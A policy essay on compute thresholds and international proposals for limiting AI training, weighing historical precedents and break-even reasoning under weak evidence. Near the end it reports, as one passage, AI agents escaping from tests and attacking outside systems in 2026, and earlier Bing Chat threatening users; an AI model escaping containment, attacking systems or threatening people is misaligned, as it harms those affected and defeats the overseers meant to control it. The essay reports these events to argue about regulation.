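Gains in training efficiency can also make runs harder to detect. An H100 chip running at 30% of its peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10,000 chips about 13 months. When the same model needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 chips can train it in the same time, and the site draws about as much power as 100 homes instead of 10,000. If efficiency triples every year, this hundredfold reduction takes a little over four years.

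The same arithmetic applies to nuclear breakout time, the shortest time in which a country could make enough material for one bomb. A country with a fixed number of centrifuges has a roughly fixed breakout time, but the time to train a given model on a fixed number of hidden chips would fall by two-thirds every year.

Chips are getting cheaper as well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If efficiency also triples each year, the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year (3 × 1.49). Sastry and colleagues put the price of renting 10²⁶ operations in early 2024 at $100 million or more, which no university or start-up could afford. If costs fell by a factor of 4.5 a year for three years, training an equally capable model would cost about $1.1 million.

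The old speed limits on exported computers are the nearest precedent, but regulators then only had to account for computers getting faster, because the calculations that weapons designers wanted to run stayed about the same size. With AI, hardware is improving and the amount of computation needed to reach a given capability is also falling.

Regulators can lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing it at least once a year, and the ozone treaty's adjustment rule is a precedent for tightening limits quickly. But each reduction brings more developers and smaller sites under regulation. Barnett expects compute controls to become infeasible if a single consumer chip can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. The number of chips needed to train a given model would fall from 10,000 to one in about eight years if efficiency tripled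 every year, or in four if it rose tenfold every year. This calculation ignores faster chips and the limits of one chip's memory.

### Compute that a training limit misses

Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and pick the best. Both methods use more compute during inference, which is when someone runs the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing legal thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches duties to inference. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first models trained to reason at length gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

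Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a particular purpose, has a similar effect. It typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so it will rarely push a model over a threshold. The same work quotes Sara Hooker's view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

Barnett argues that heavy inference is less of a loophole if it also requires a large cluster, because inspectors would already be watching those. This holds only while dangerous uses need that much computing. A developer pays for training once but for inference with every use, so inference is a poor replacement for training in a product with millions of users, though an attacker who needs one good answer might accept the cost.

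A developer could also split training among several sites, each too small to fall under a rule on cluster size. Developers already train across sites for ordinary commercial reasons. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained on more than one cluster. The length of training runs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Developers who reach that limit may spread their training across more sites.

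Those two models came from very large companies with huge data centres, so they are weak evidence that anyone could secretly train a leading model on hundreds of small clusters. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to spread training that widely. Barnett treats it as a risk to prepare for, and suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the heavy data traffic that such training would cause. A total-compute threshold would still legally cover a run split among sites, but regulators would have to find every site. Buyers got around the old computer controls similarly, by linking machines that needed no licence.

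### What firms would invent

Limits on CFCs led firms to invent safer chemicals, and Dugoua found that research on substitutes more than doubled after the treaty. Limits on compute would probably lead firms to invent training methods that need less of it. Both are examples of induced innovation, meaning invention that a policy or a price encourages. New refrigerants made the next round of CFC limits cheaper and easier to agree on, but new training methods would make the next round of compute limits stricter for everyone and harder to enforce.

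A compute cap also gives developers little reason to make their models safer, because it forbids a harmless model above the threshold and allows a dangerous one below it. To get something like the ozone result, a rule would have to favour models that are useful but not dangerous. Barnett suggests permitting some training for narrow, safe purposes, which would partly do this if inspectors could tell what a training run was for.

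It is unclear how much extra innovation a cap would cause. Sastry and colleagues accept that scrutiny above a threshold could encourage research on algorithms, but note that developers already have very strong reasons to do this research, since better algorithms let them get more from the chips they have. A cap may not add much innovation if firms are already trying as hard as they can.

A cap on training compute could still change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a lasting shortage of compute might steer research towards methods that make better use of small training runs, as happens to some extent in academic laboratories. Such methods would undermine a cap. American export controls on AI chips offer a possible test. If scarcity redirects research, Chinese developers should have improved the efficiency of small runs faster than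 American firms did. The comparison would have to exclude gains from distilling American models, which scarcity also encourages.

Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would have to restrict some research as well as compute. The ozone treaty relied on chemists to invent substitutes and did not restrict research, so its success is not evidence of whether states could agree to stop a line of research or check that others had stopped. The Asilomar pause is a closer precedent, but it was temporary and covered a small field whose members had asked for it.

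### Why compute still sets the frontier

The best counterargument is that more efficient training has not made large amounts of compute less valuable to the leading developers. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and describes progress as "dominated by scale". The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. If efficiency triples every year, a small developer will need 2.1 years before it can use 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP. By then, at the present growth rate, the leaders will be using nearly 30 times as much compute as today, and they will have the more efficient methods too.

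That lead matters if stronger models can protect against weaker ones, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. It helps little against a danger that has no good defence. Sastry and colleagues argue that society should use large, governable computers to prepare defences before dangerous capabilities spread. The time for this may be short, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best model with publicly available weights six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

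There is also evidence that efficiency depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The paper also estimates that two changes whose benefits grew with scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from using a few inventions on ever larger computers.

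If so, a cap would slow efficiency along with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose capability is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With compute fixed at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further adds nothing without more compute.

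This evidence supports a cap more than simple threshold arithmetic suggests, but it is far from settled. Gundlach and colleagues experimented with at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, which is still well below today's largest training runs. Epoch AI considers better data at least as important as scale, and notes that models had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute.

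A rough calculation shows how much the delay from a compute cap depends on efficiency growth. Suppose that compute and efficiency multiply, that leading developers are already at the cap, and that a certain danger requires a hundredfold increase in the product of the two. Without a cap, if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the product grows fifteenfold a year and the danger arrives in 1.7 years. With compute fixed and efficiency still tripling each year, it arrives in 4.2 years, a delay of 2.5 years. If the cap also slowed efficiency growth to 1.6 times a year, the danger would arrive in almost ten years. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year with or without a cap, the cap delays the danger by only about ten months.

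In all of these cases, a fixed cap is useful only for delaying the danger, whereas a CFC phase-out can prevent it permanently. The Cold War controls on supercomputers are therefore a closer precedent than the ozone treaty.

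## Judging five proposals for regulating compute

The main laws that refer to training compute, in the European Union, California and New York, use a compute threshold to decide which developers must report and take precautions. They do not limit how large a model a developer who complies may train. Stronger proposals range from a treaty banning large training runs to a market in compute permits. Each relies on different precedents, so history may support one fairly well and another hardly at all. Whether a proposal is worth trying also depends on how great the danger is and whether the measure is strong enough to help.

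### Duties above a compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

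California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act copies both thresholds. It also requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

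| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

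The New York total includes later training by the same developer, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer who trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then improves it with another 3 × 10²⁵ therefore crosses the threshold. Large developers can already register through a state portal, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that a similar Illinois law, also starting in 2027, requires independent audits.

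The EU has begun to enforce its rules. The Commission's new powers include demanding access to a model to evaluate it (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A reform in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In late August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

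Bommasani and colleagues argue for disclosure by citing the best-known precedents, tobacco and energy companies that hid what they knew about the dangers of their products. They add that openness can protect a careful company. Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' deception, and a 1998 settlement required them to pay an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years. These cases show that companies sometimes hide dangers, but not that a reporting duty would have prevented the harm.

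The Montreal Protocol is a better test, because governments did report their production. Their reports let the parties set limits and follow progress, but air samples were needed to expose the illegal CFC-11. A reporting duty therefore needs an independent check as a support factor, and training compute mostly lacks one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

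The threshold must also change as training methods improve. The European Commission can revise the EU threshold by a delegated act, which does not need full parliamentary approval and works something like the ozone treaty's adjustment rule. California is less flexible because its Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits planned from 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing a provision that let the attorney general make adjustments by regulation.

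Critics can fairly say that training compute is the wrong measure because it leaves out heavy use of compute after training. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are imperfect and advise regulators to be ready to change the unit of measurement as well as the number. Changing the unit can be slow. American officials took about six years to replace the outdated unit in their computer export controls.

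Historical evidence moderately supports these duties as a way to inform governments about what developers are doing, but offers much less support for the claim that disclosure alone makes anyone safer. Transparency procedures made no detectable difference in the treaties that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed, although a state that can fine a company has more power over it than a treaty has over a government.

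### A cap or pause by treaty

Two detailed plans for an international limit appeared in 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues call theirs a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would not run beyond a set number of operations, and an international registry would track each chip from the factory onwards. Governments would also set quotas for chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues compare to those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances.

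The other plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a full draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor all training above 10²² FLOP. People could keep using existing models, including several that exceed the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The coalition would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

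The 16-chip figure fits the thresholds quite well. Sixteen chips, each performing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about six and a half years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule within a month, but could not realistically train a banned model. If training efficiency tripled every year, then in four years the same cluster could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴-FLOP model in about a month, which is one reason the plan also restricts research.

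Al Ramiah and colleagues cite four precedents, and they are of very unequal value:

- **The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.** The evidence leans towards the view that it restrained some members. But it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while others promised not to acquire any. A compute cap would require the leading countries to restrain themselves.
- **The Chemical Weapons Convention.** Inspectors have verified the destruction of nearly all the stockpiles that its 193 members declared, and they monitor ordinary chemical plants that could make weapons. This is good evidence that inspectors can oversee an industry with peaceful uses. It says less about what governments did not declare, and the inspectors have since had to investigate chemical attacks in Syria.
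- **Operation Warp Speed.** The US government helped companies to produce covid vaccines within a year by paying them in advance. This shows how fast a government can act, but the companies wanted to make vaccines. AI developers do not want to stop training.
- **The Wassenaar Arrangement.** In this voluntary agreement, 42 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive technology. It has no inspectors, and China is not a member. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite scholars who found no noticeable effect on arms sales.

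All four are agreements or programmes that governments adopted. The Baruch Plan is missing, although it resembles a compute pause more closely than vaccine contracts do.

The most important support factor is a way for rivals to verify each other's training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes proposed devices that would let a state prove how much compute went into a model, or that particular chips had never trained a model above a threshold. The proof would cover only those chips, so the coalition would still have to find all the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that finding them is hard, because factories make millions of AI chips a year and the chips are easy to move. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have constant physical access.

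Participation matters as much. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They believe their coalition could attract or pressure almost everyone else into joining, but concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist. Uuk reports that the EU is trying again for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. However, a general pact is a much smaller commitment than a ban on large training runs.

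Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement would give up useful future models and the American lead, could leak secrets to foreign inspectors, and might make some authoritarian abuses easier. Their best argument is that these drawbacks are small next to a 10% chance of human extinction, and that nuclear regulators guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Someone who accepts that probability has a strong reason to try a cap even if it may fail, but the size of the danger is not evidence that a cap would reduce it.

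The historical support for a lasting cap is weak. Support for a temporary cap is somewhat better, because export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably slowed some countries down, but that evidence mostly concerns powerful states restraining others.

### Chips only for countries that join

A milder plan would use access to chips to persuade countries to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules for advanced AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield's model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the ozone treaty's trade restrictions are at least as close a precedent, since they also penalised countries for staying outside.

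The ozone restrictions probably helped bring countries into the treaty, as Barrett's theory and Hoffman and colleagues' finding on enforcement would suggest. But the evidence is not enough to separate their effect from that of the production caps or the money for developing countries.

The threat works only if a country would lose more by staying out than by accepting the rules. Suppose access to advanced chips is worth $8 billion a year to a country, and regulating its developers would cost it $5 billion, so it gains $3 billion by joining. If it later learns to make chips that are almost as good, access may be worth only $4 billion, and it would do better to leave.

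Chips look promising on this count for now, because few companies can make them. But the ozone treaty also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, and Belfield's plan has no equivalent penalty. A chip agreement would put similar pressure on a country with its own chip industry only if members also refused to buy AI services from it. Belfield adds that the plan would be much less compelling if developers needed far less compute or could easily spread training over many sites.

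The United States issued progressively stricter export controls on advanced chips in 2022, 2023 and 2024 to impede China's AI development. These controls work differently from the ozone penalty, which ended when a country joined and followed the same rules as everyone else. A rival targeted by an export ban cannot end it that way. In the example, a country under a permanent ban loses the $8 billion whatever it does, so regulating its developers would only add a $5 billion cost. It has a strong reason to make its own chips and no additional reason to regulate AI. A failure of the American controls to change Chinese policy on AI safety is therefore not evidence against an open agreement, nor would slowing Chinese developers down be evidence that other countries would join one.

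It is also hard to measure what the controls have achieved. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. Their example is DeepSeek, which matched leading models at a fraction of the cost by using designs that activate only part of a network at a time and compress the data it holds in memory. This explanation is plausible, but other developers also benefit from cheaper training, and DeepSeek might have found the same methods even with unlimited chips. One company's success is also weak evidence about a whole industry.

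Scher and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers were six months behind American ones in 2025, but the controls may have caused all of that gap or none of it. A better test would compare the growth in Chinese developers' training compute before and after October 2022 with growth among similar developers whom the rules did not affect. There are few such developers outside the United States, and American firms are a poor comparison because they might have gained chips that Chinese buyers could not get. The initial effect would also look too small if companies stocked up on chips before the rules applied.

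Supporters of the controls can reasonably answer that a few months could matter if AI is advancing quickly. Critics can answer that the controls weaken the threat of withholding chips, because a country that has already lost access and built a substitute has little to lose by staying outside a later agreement. This argument is a serious problem for Belfield's plan, which builds on the existing controls. History gives moderate support to an open agreement that withholds chips from outsiders, as long as members keep control of the supply, but the American controls add very little to that support.

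### Payments and shared access

Members could reward countries that accept limits instead of threatening outsiders. Belfield's agency would check compliance, but it would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes using money from selling compute permits to pay for auditors and test facilities in countries that lack them. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The other obvious model is the Multilateral Fund, which helped developing countries replace CFCs.

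The fund shows that richer countries will pay poorer ones to follow environmental limits, and will keep paying for decades. It probably also helped recruit members, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the trade restrictions.

The fund also had a definite cost to cover, because an engineer could estimate the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory. A country that agrees not to train large models gives up benefits nobody can price, such as future medicines or military strength, so it could always claim that its sacrifice was worth more than it was paid.

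The sums would also be different. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the $695 million the parties agreed for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029 would buy about 22,000 chips, perhaps enough to train one or two leading models. Shared access might be cheaper than giving countries their own chips, because many users can take turns on the same hardware.

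The kind of technology members share also affects safety. A factory converted to make ozone-safe refrigerators does little to help anyone break the ozone treaty, but a country that receives thousands of AI chips could use them for banned training. Uranium enrichment plants pose the same problem. Offering access to models in a monitored data centre would be less risky than shipping chips, and members could withdraw access from a country that broke the rules. However, the offer might be less attractive because members could withdraw it. Christoph wants to spare emerging economies a choice between depending on others and an expensive attempt at self-sufficiency, but they would still be depending on others if they used a service that foreigners could switch off.

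Payments may also go to countries that would never have trained a dangerous model. If 100 countries accept money not to train above the threshold, but only three could have afforded to, the payments have changed the training plans of at most three. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's membership may overstate its effect in the same way, because many countries without nuclear ambitions joined. The payments could still be useful if they persuade the other 97 countries to report chip shipments or admit inspectors, because an international registry would need their help.

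A development fund is unlikely to persuade the United States and China, whose restraint matters most, to change course. The historical cases therefore give moderate support for using a fund to recruit poorer countries, but only weak support for using one to restrain the leading developers.

### Tradable compute permits

Under cap-and-trade, a regulator limits total pollution and divides the total into permits that companies can sell to each other. Companies that can cut their pollution cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to companies that find cutting expensive. Total pollution stays within the limit, and most of the cuts happen where they cost least.

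Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum, proposes the same for large training runs, with an adjustment for risk. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier for the permits it needs. A developer with good safeguards might need permits for half the compute it used, and a careless one for twice its compute. Safety work would therefore save developers money. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules.

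As a side effect, the multiplier makes the actual limit on compute depend on the evaluators. Suppose the regulator issues permits for 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers can use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP between them if they all earn a multiplier of 0.5, but only 5 × 10²⁶ if they all have a multiplier of 2. Developers would have a large financial interest in the evaluators' results.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Because companies would buy the permits before building anything, this tax would be harder to evade, as long as governments watched industrial zones closely.

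Bornstein and Bedi propose a permit system for running AI models rather than training them. They want it to make AI more efficient, save energy and help smaller companies. They describe two ways carbon markets give out free permits. Under grandfathering, a company's allowance is a fraction of its past emissions. If it emitted 100 units and the fraction is 0.9, it gets permits for 90. Under benchmarking, the allowance depends on current output and an efficiency standard. An AI company might receive permits for 100 operations for every answer its model gives. If it needs only 80, it can sell the other 20.

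Benchmarking rewards efficiency but does not by itself limit total compute. A company that gives twice as many answers gets twice as many permits. That may suit Bornstein and Bedi's purpose, but it would be a poor way to restrain dangerous training. More efficient training weakens any compute limit, so a system designed to encourage it could work against a safety cap.

The main precedent is the European carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price collapsed, but they later tightened the cap. Christoph reports that emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. This figure does not show how much of the fall the market caused, because recessions and subsidies for wind and solar power could also have reduced emissions. Bornstein and Bedi cite a 2003 review that found permit systems had reduced air pollution at low cost. Together, these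 cases are reasonable evidence that governments can run such markets and correct early mistakes.

Carbon markets have a support factor that compute lacks. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whoever emits it, so trading permits doesn't increase the damage. Trading compute permits can increase the danger because it lets one developer train a larger model. Suppose ten developers each hold permits for 10²⁶ FLOP. If one buys all the others' permits, it can train a single model with 10²⁷ FLOP, which may be far more dangerous than ten smaller ones, even though the total compute is the same. Adding a separate limit for each training run would fix this, but that limit would then provide much of the safety benefit.

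Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might divide their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments might misuse the monitoring to spy on companies, but argues that imperfect pricing is still better than none. This argument is strong for carbon, because even a low price discourages some pollution. A low price for compute might only slow the richest developers slightly while pushing smaller ones out. Christoph's risk multiplier is the best reply to this problem, since it would reward safety directly, but regulators would need tests that distinguish safe developers from those that merely do well on tests. The ozone treaty also weighted chemicals by the damage they did, but chemists could measure that damage.

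Companies might also move their training to countries that don't require permits. Carbon regulators give away many permits partly to stop factories from leaving, and a compute market would need either to do the same or to include a very wide group of countries. The historical evidence moderately supports using permits to limit a total that regulators can measure, but only weakly supports the idea that trading compute permits would make AI safer.

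### The five judgements

| Proposal | Precedents | What they establish | Missing or uncertain support factor | Historical support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties above a compute threshold | Tobacco and energy companies, ozone reporting | Companies may hide risks, and reports help regulators if outsiders can check them | Independent measurement of compute, thresholds that keep up with technology | Moderate for informing governments, weak for preventing harm |
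| International cap or pause | Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, Cold War export controls | States can agree on limits and inspections, and can sometimes delay others | Verification between rivals, leaders willing to restrain themselves | Weak for a lasting cap, slightly better for a delay |
| Chips only for members | Ozone trade restrictions, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Penalties for staying out can make joining worthwhile | Members' continued control of chip supply, a real chance for outsiders to join | Moderate for an open agreement, very little from US controls |
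| Payments and shared access | Multilateral Fund, help with peaceful nuclear technology | Richer countries will pay, and payments probably help recruit poorer ones | A measurable cost of restraint, benefits that do not add to the danger | Moderate for poorer countries, weak for leading developers |
| Tradable compute permits | European carbon market, air pollution permits | Governments can run permit markets and correct early mistakes | Units that are equally harmful whoever uses them, reliable safety tests | Moderate for limiting a total, weak for making AI safer |

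## Deciding when the historical evidence is weak

None of the five proposals has more than moderate historical support. But waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and weak evidence can be enough for a government to choose well between waiting and acting.

If a rule costs 10 and has probability p of preventing a loss of 50, its expected benefit is 50p. The rule is worth adopting when 50p exceeds 10, which means when p is above 20%. Officials therefore only have to judge whether the rule's chance of working is above 20%, not whether it will probably work.

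A precedent changes the decision only if it moves the estimated chance of success across the break-even point of 20%. One that raises the estimate from 15% to 25% turns an expected loss of 2.5 into an expected gain of 2.5, so officials would adopt a rule they would otherwise have rejected. If the estimate instead rises from 25% to 35%, the expected net gain grows from 2.5 to 7.5, but officials would have adopted the rule anyway.

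In deciding whether to adopt a rule, the size of the loss it would prevent often matters more than the precedents. A rule that imposes a loss of 10 breaks even with a 2% chance of preventing a loss of 500, but needs an 80% chance if the loss it would prevent is only 12.5. Someone who expects AI to do great damage can therefore support a compute cap on weaker historical evidence than someone who does not.

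The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. The break-even calculation partly avoids this problem. It gives the minimum probability needed to justify a rule, so people need to argue only about whether the real probability is higher.

A more serious problem is that almost any rule passes if the imagined loss is large enough. At a loss of 1,000, a 1% chance of preventing it is enough. But a rule might also cause such a loss, for example by driving development to a country with no safeguards. Its chance of preventing the loss must then exceed its chance of causing it by at least one percentage point. When the possible loss is that large, the cost of the rule hardly matters, and the main question is whether the rule is more likely to prevent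 the loss than to cause it.

### The value of waiting

A government can also postpone its decision on a rule. Suppose the rule has a 25% chance of working, and officials will learn within a year whether it does, perhaps by watching another country. Adopting it now has an expected value of 2.5. If they wait, they incur the cost of 10 only if the rule turns out to work, so waiting has an expected value of 10 (0.25 × 40) if the delay causes no harm. Waiting is then better, even though the rule passes the break-even test. Adopting now is better only if a year's delay would forfeit more than 60% of the benefit.

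This assumes that the government pays the full cost of a rule that fails. If it can repeal the rule after a year, having spent only 2, adopting now is worth 8.5 (0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 2). That is better than waiting if the delay would lose more than 12% of the benefit. Such a trial is better than never adopting the rule if the rule has more than about a 5% chance of working (2/42).

Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to act early or to wait. Early action makes sense when the harm is permanent, and developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. But rules can also be hard to undo, which is a reason to wait. The United States kept its encryption controls for almost nine years after PGP had spread abroad. A mistaken rule can also spread to other places. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's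 choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world, and New York has already copied the law's thresholds.

Waiting is also useless if it produces no new evidence. This happens when every country waits for another to regulate first, or when developers won't reveal what they know unless the rule requires it.

### How much proof to demand

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change from month to month, but a major law takes years and evidence about new risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Evidence that current safety practices work is also limited, partly because developers report few incidents.

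Several prominent people want stronger evidence before governments adopt new AI rules. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Seventeen researchers argued more narrowly in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

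The drawbacks they worry about are real. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that SB 53 makes companies spend time and money on "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Jacobs (2025) reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Andreessen Horowitz warned the law could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies. Repealing the law might not reverse that damage, because repeal would not create the start-ups that the law had prevented.

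Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also neglect harms that are hard to measure, and a good record can mislead them about dangers that have not yet appeared, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded. Companies also influence the debate directly. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose.

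They add that industries called for more research to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. But this argument rests only on cases in which the danger was real. Cases in which such calls stopped a useless or harmful rule are harder to find, because nobody observes the damage the rule would have done. A person's ties to a company are likewise a reason to check their argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

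Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process regulation is more persuasive. A substantive rule limits what developers can do with AI, and a process rule limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. Their list of fifteen measures includes registering models, documenting compute use, reporting incidents and hiring outsiders to assess risks.

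The break-even arithmetic supports Casper and colleagues where a measure is cheap and easy to repeal. Registration probably qualifies, but outside risk assessments cost much more. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures. But if those developers keep their promises, a legal duty would change little for them, and smaller developers would still face the cost.

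The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the seventeen researchers' article, also helped lead the writing of the California report. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, and they count predictions, simulations and historical cases as evidence, as well as observed harms. The remaining dispute is mostly about expensive measures such as a cap on training compute. A fixed standard of proof is a poor way to settle it, because how certain policymakers need to be depends on what a rule costs and how large a loss it would prevent. If a rule would prevent a loss of $50 million, demanding 95% certainty that it will work makes sense if the rule costs $47.5 million, but 20% is enough if it costs $10 million.

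Newsom has since changed his position. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, he asked state agencies for recommendations on outside evaluators and an emergency "kill switch" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required both. People who had wanted evidence first can say that their approach worked, because the evidence came and the policy changed, but their opponents can answer that the evidence was actual attacks, two years after the veto. Waiting for incidents is reasonable only for dangers that cause small incidents before large ones.

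### AI laws as natural experiments

Process rules may produce evidence about AI's risks, but it is harder to find out whether the rules reduce those risks. Researchers might look for a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside their control divide people roughly at random into affected and unaffected groups.

There have already been some natural experiments with AI. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, *Beyond Code* (2025) compared programmers in Italy with those in France or Portugal. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the delay to estimate the tool's effects. Both studies could compare many users who had access with many who did not.

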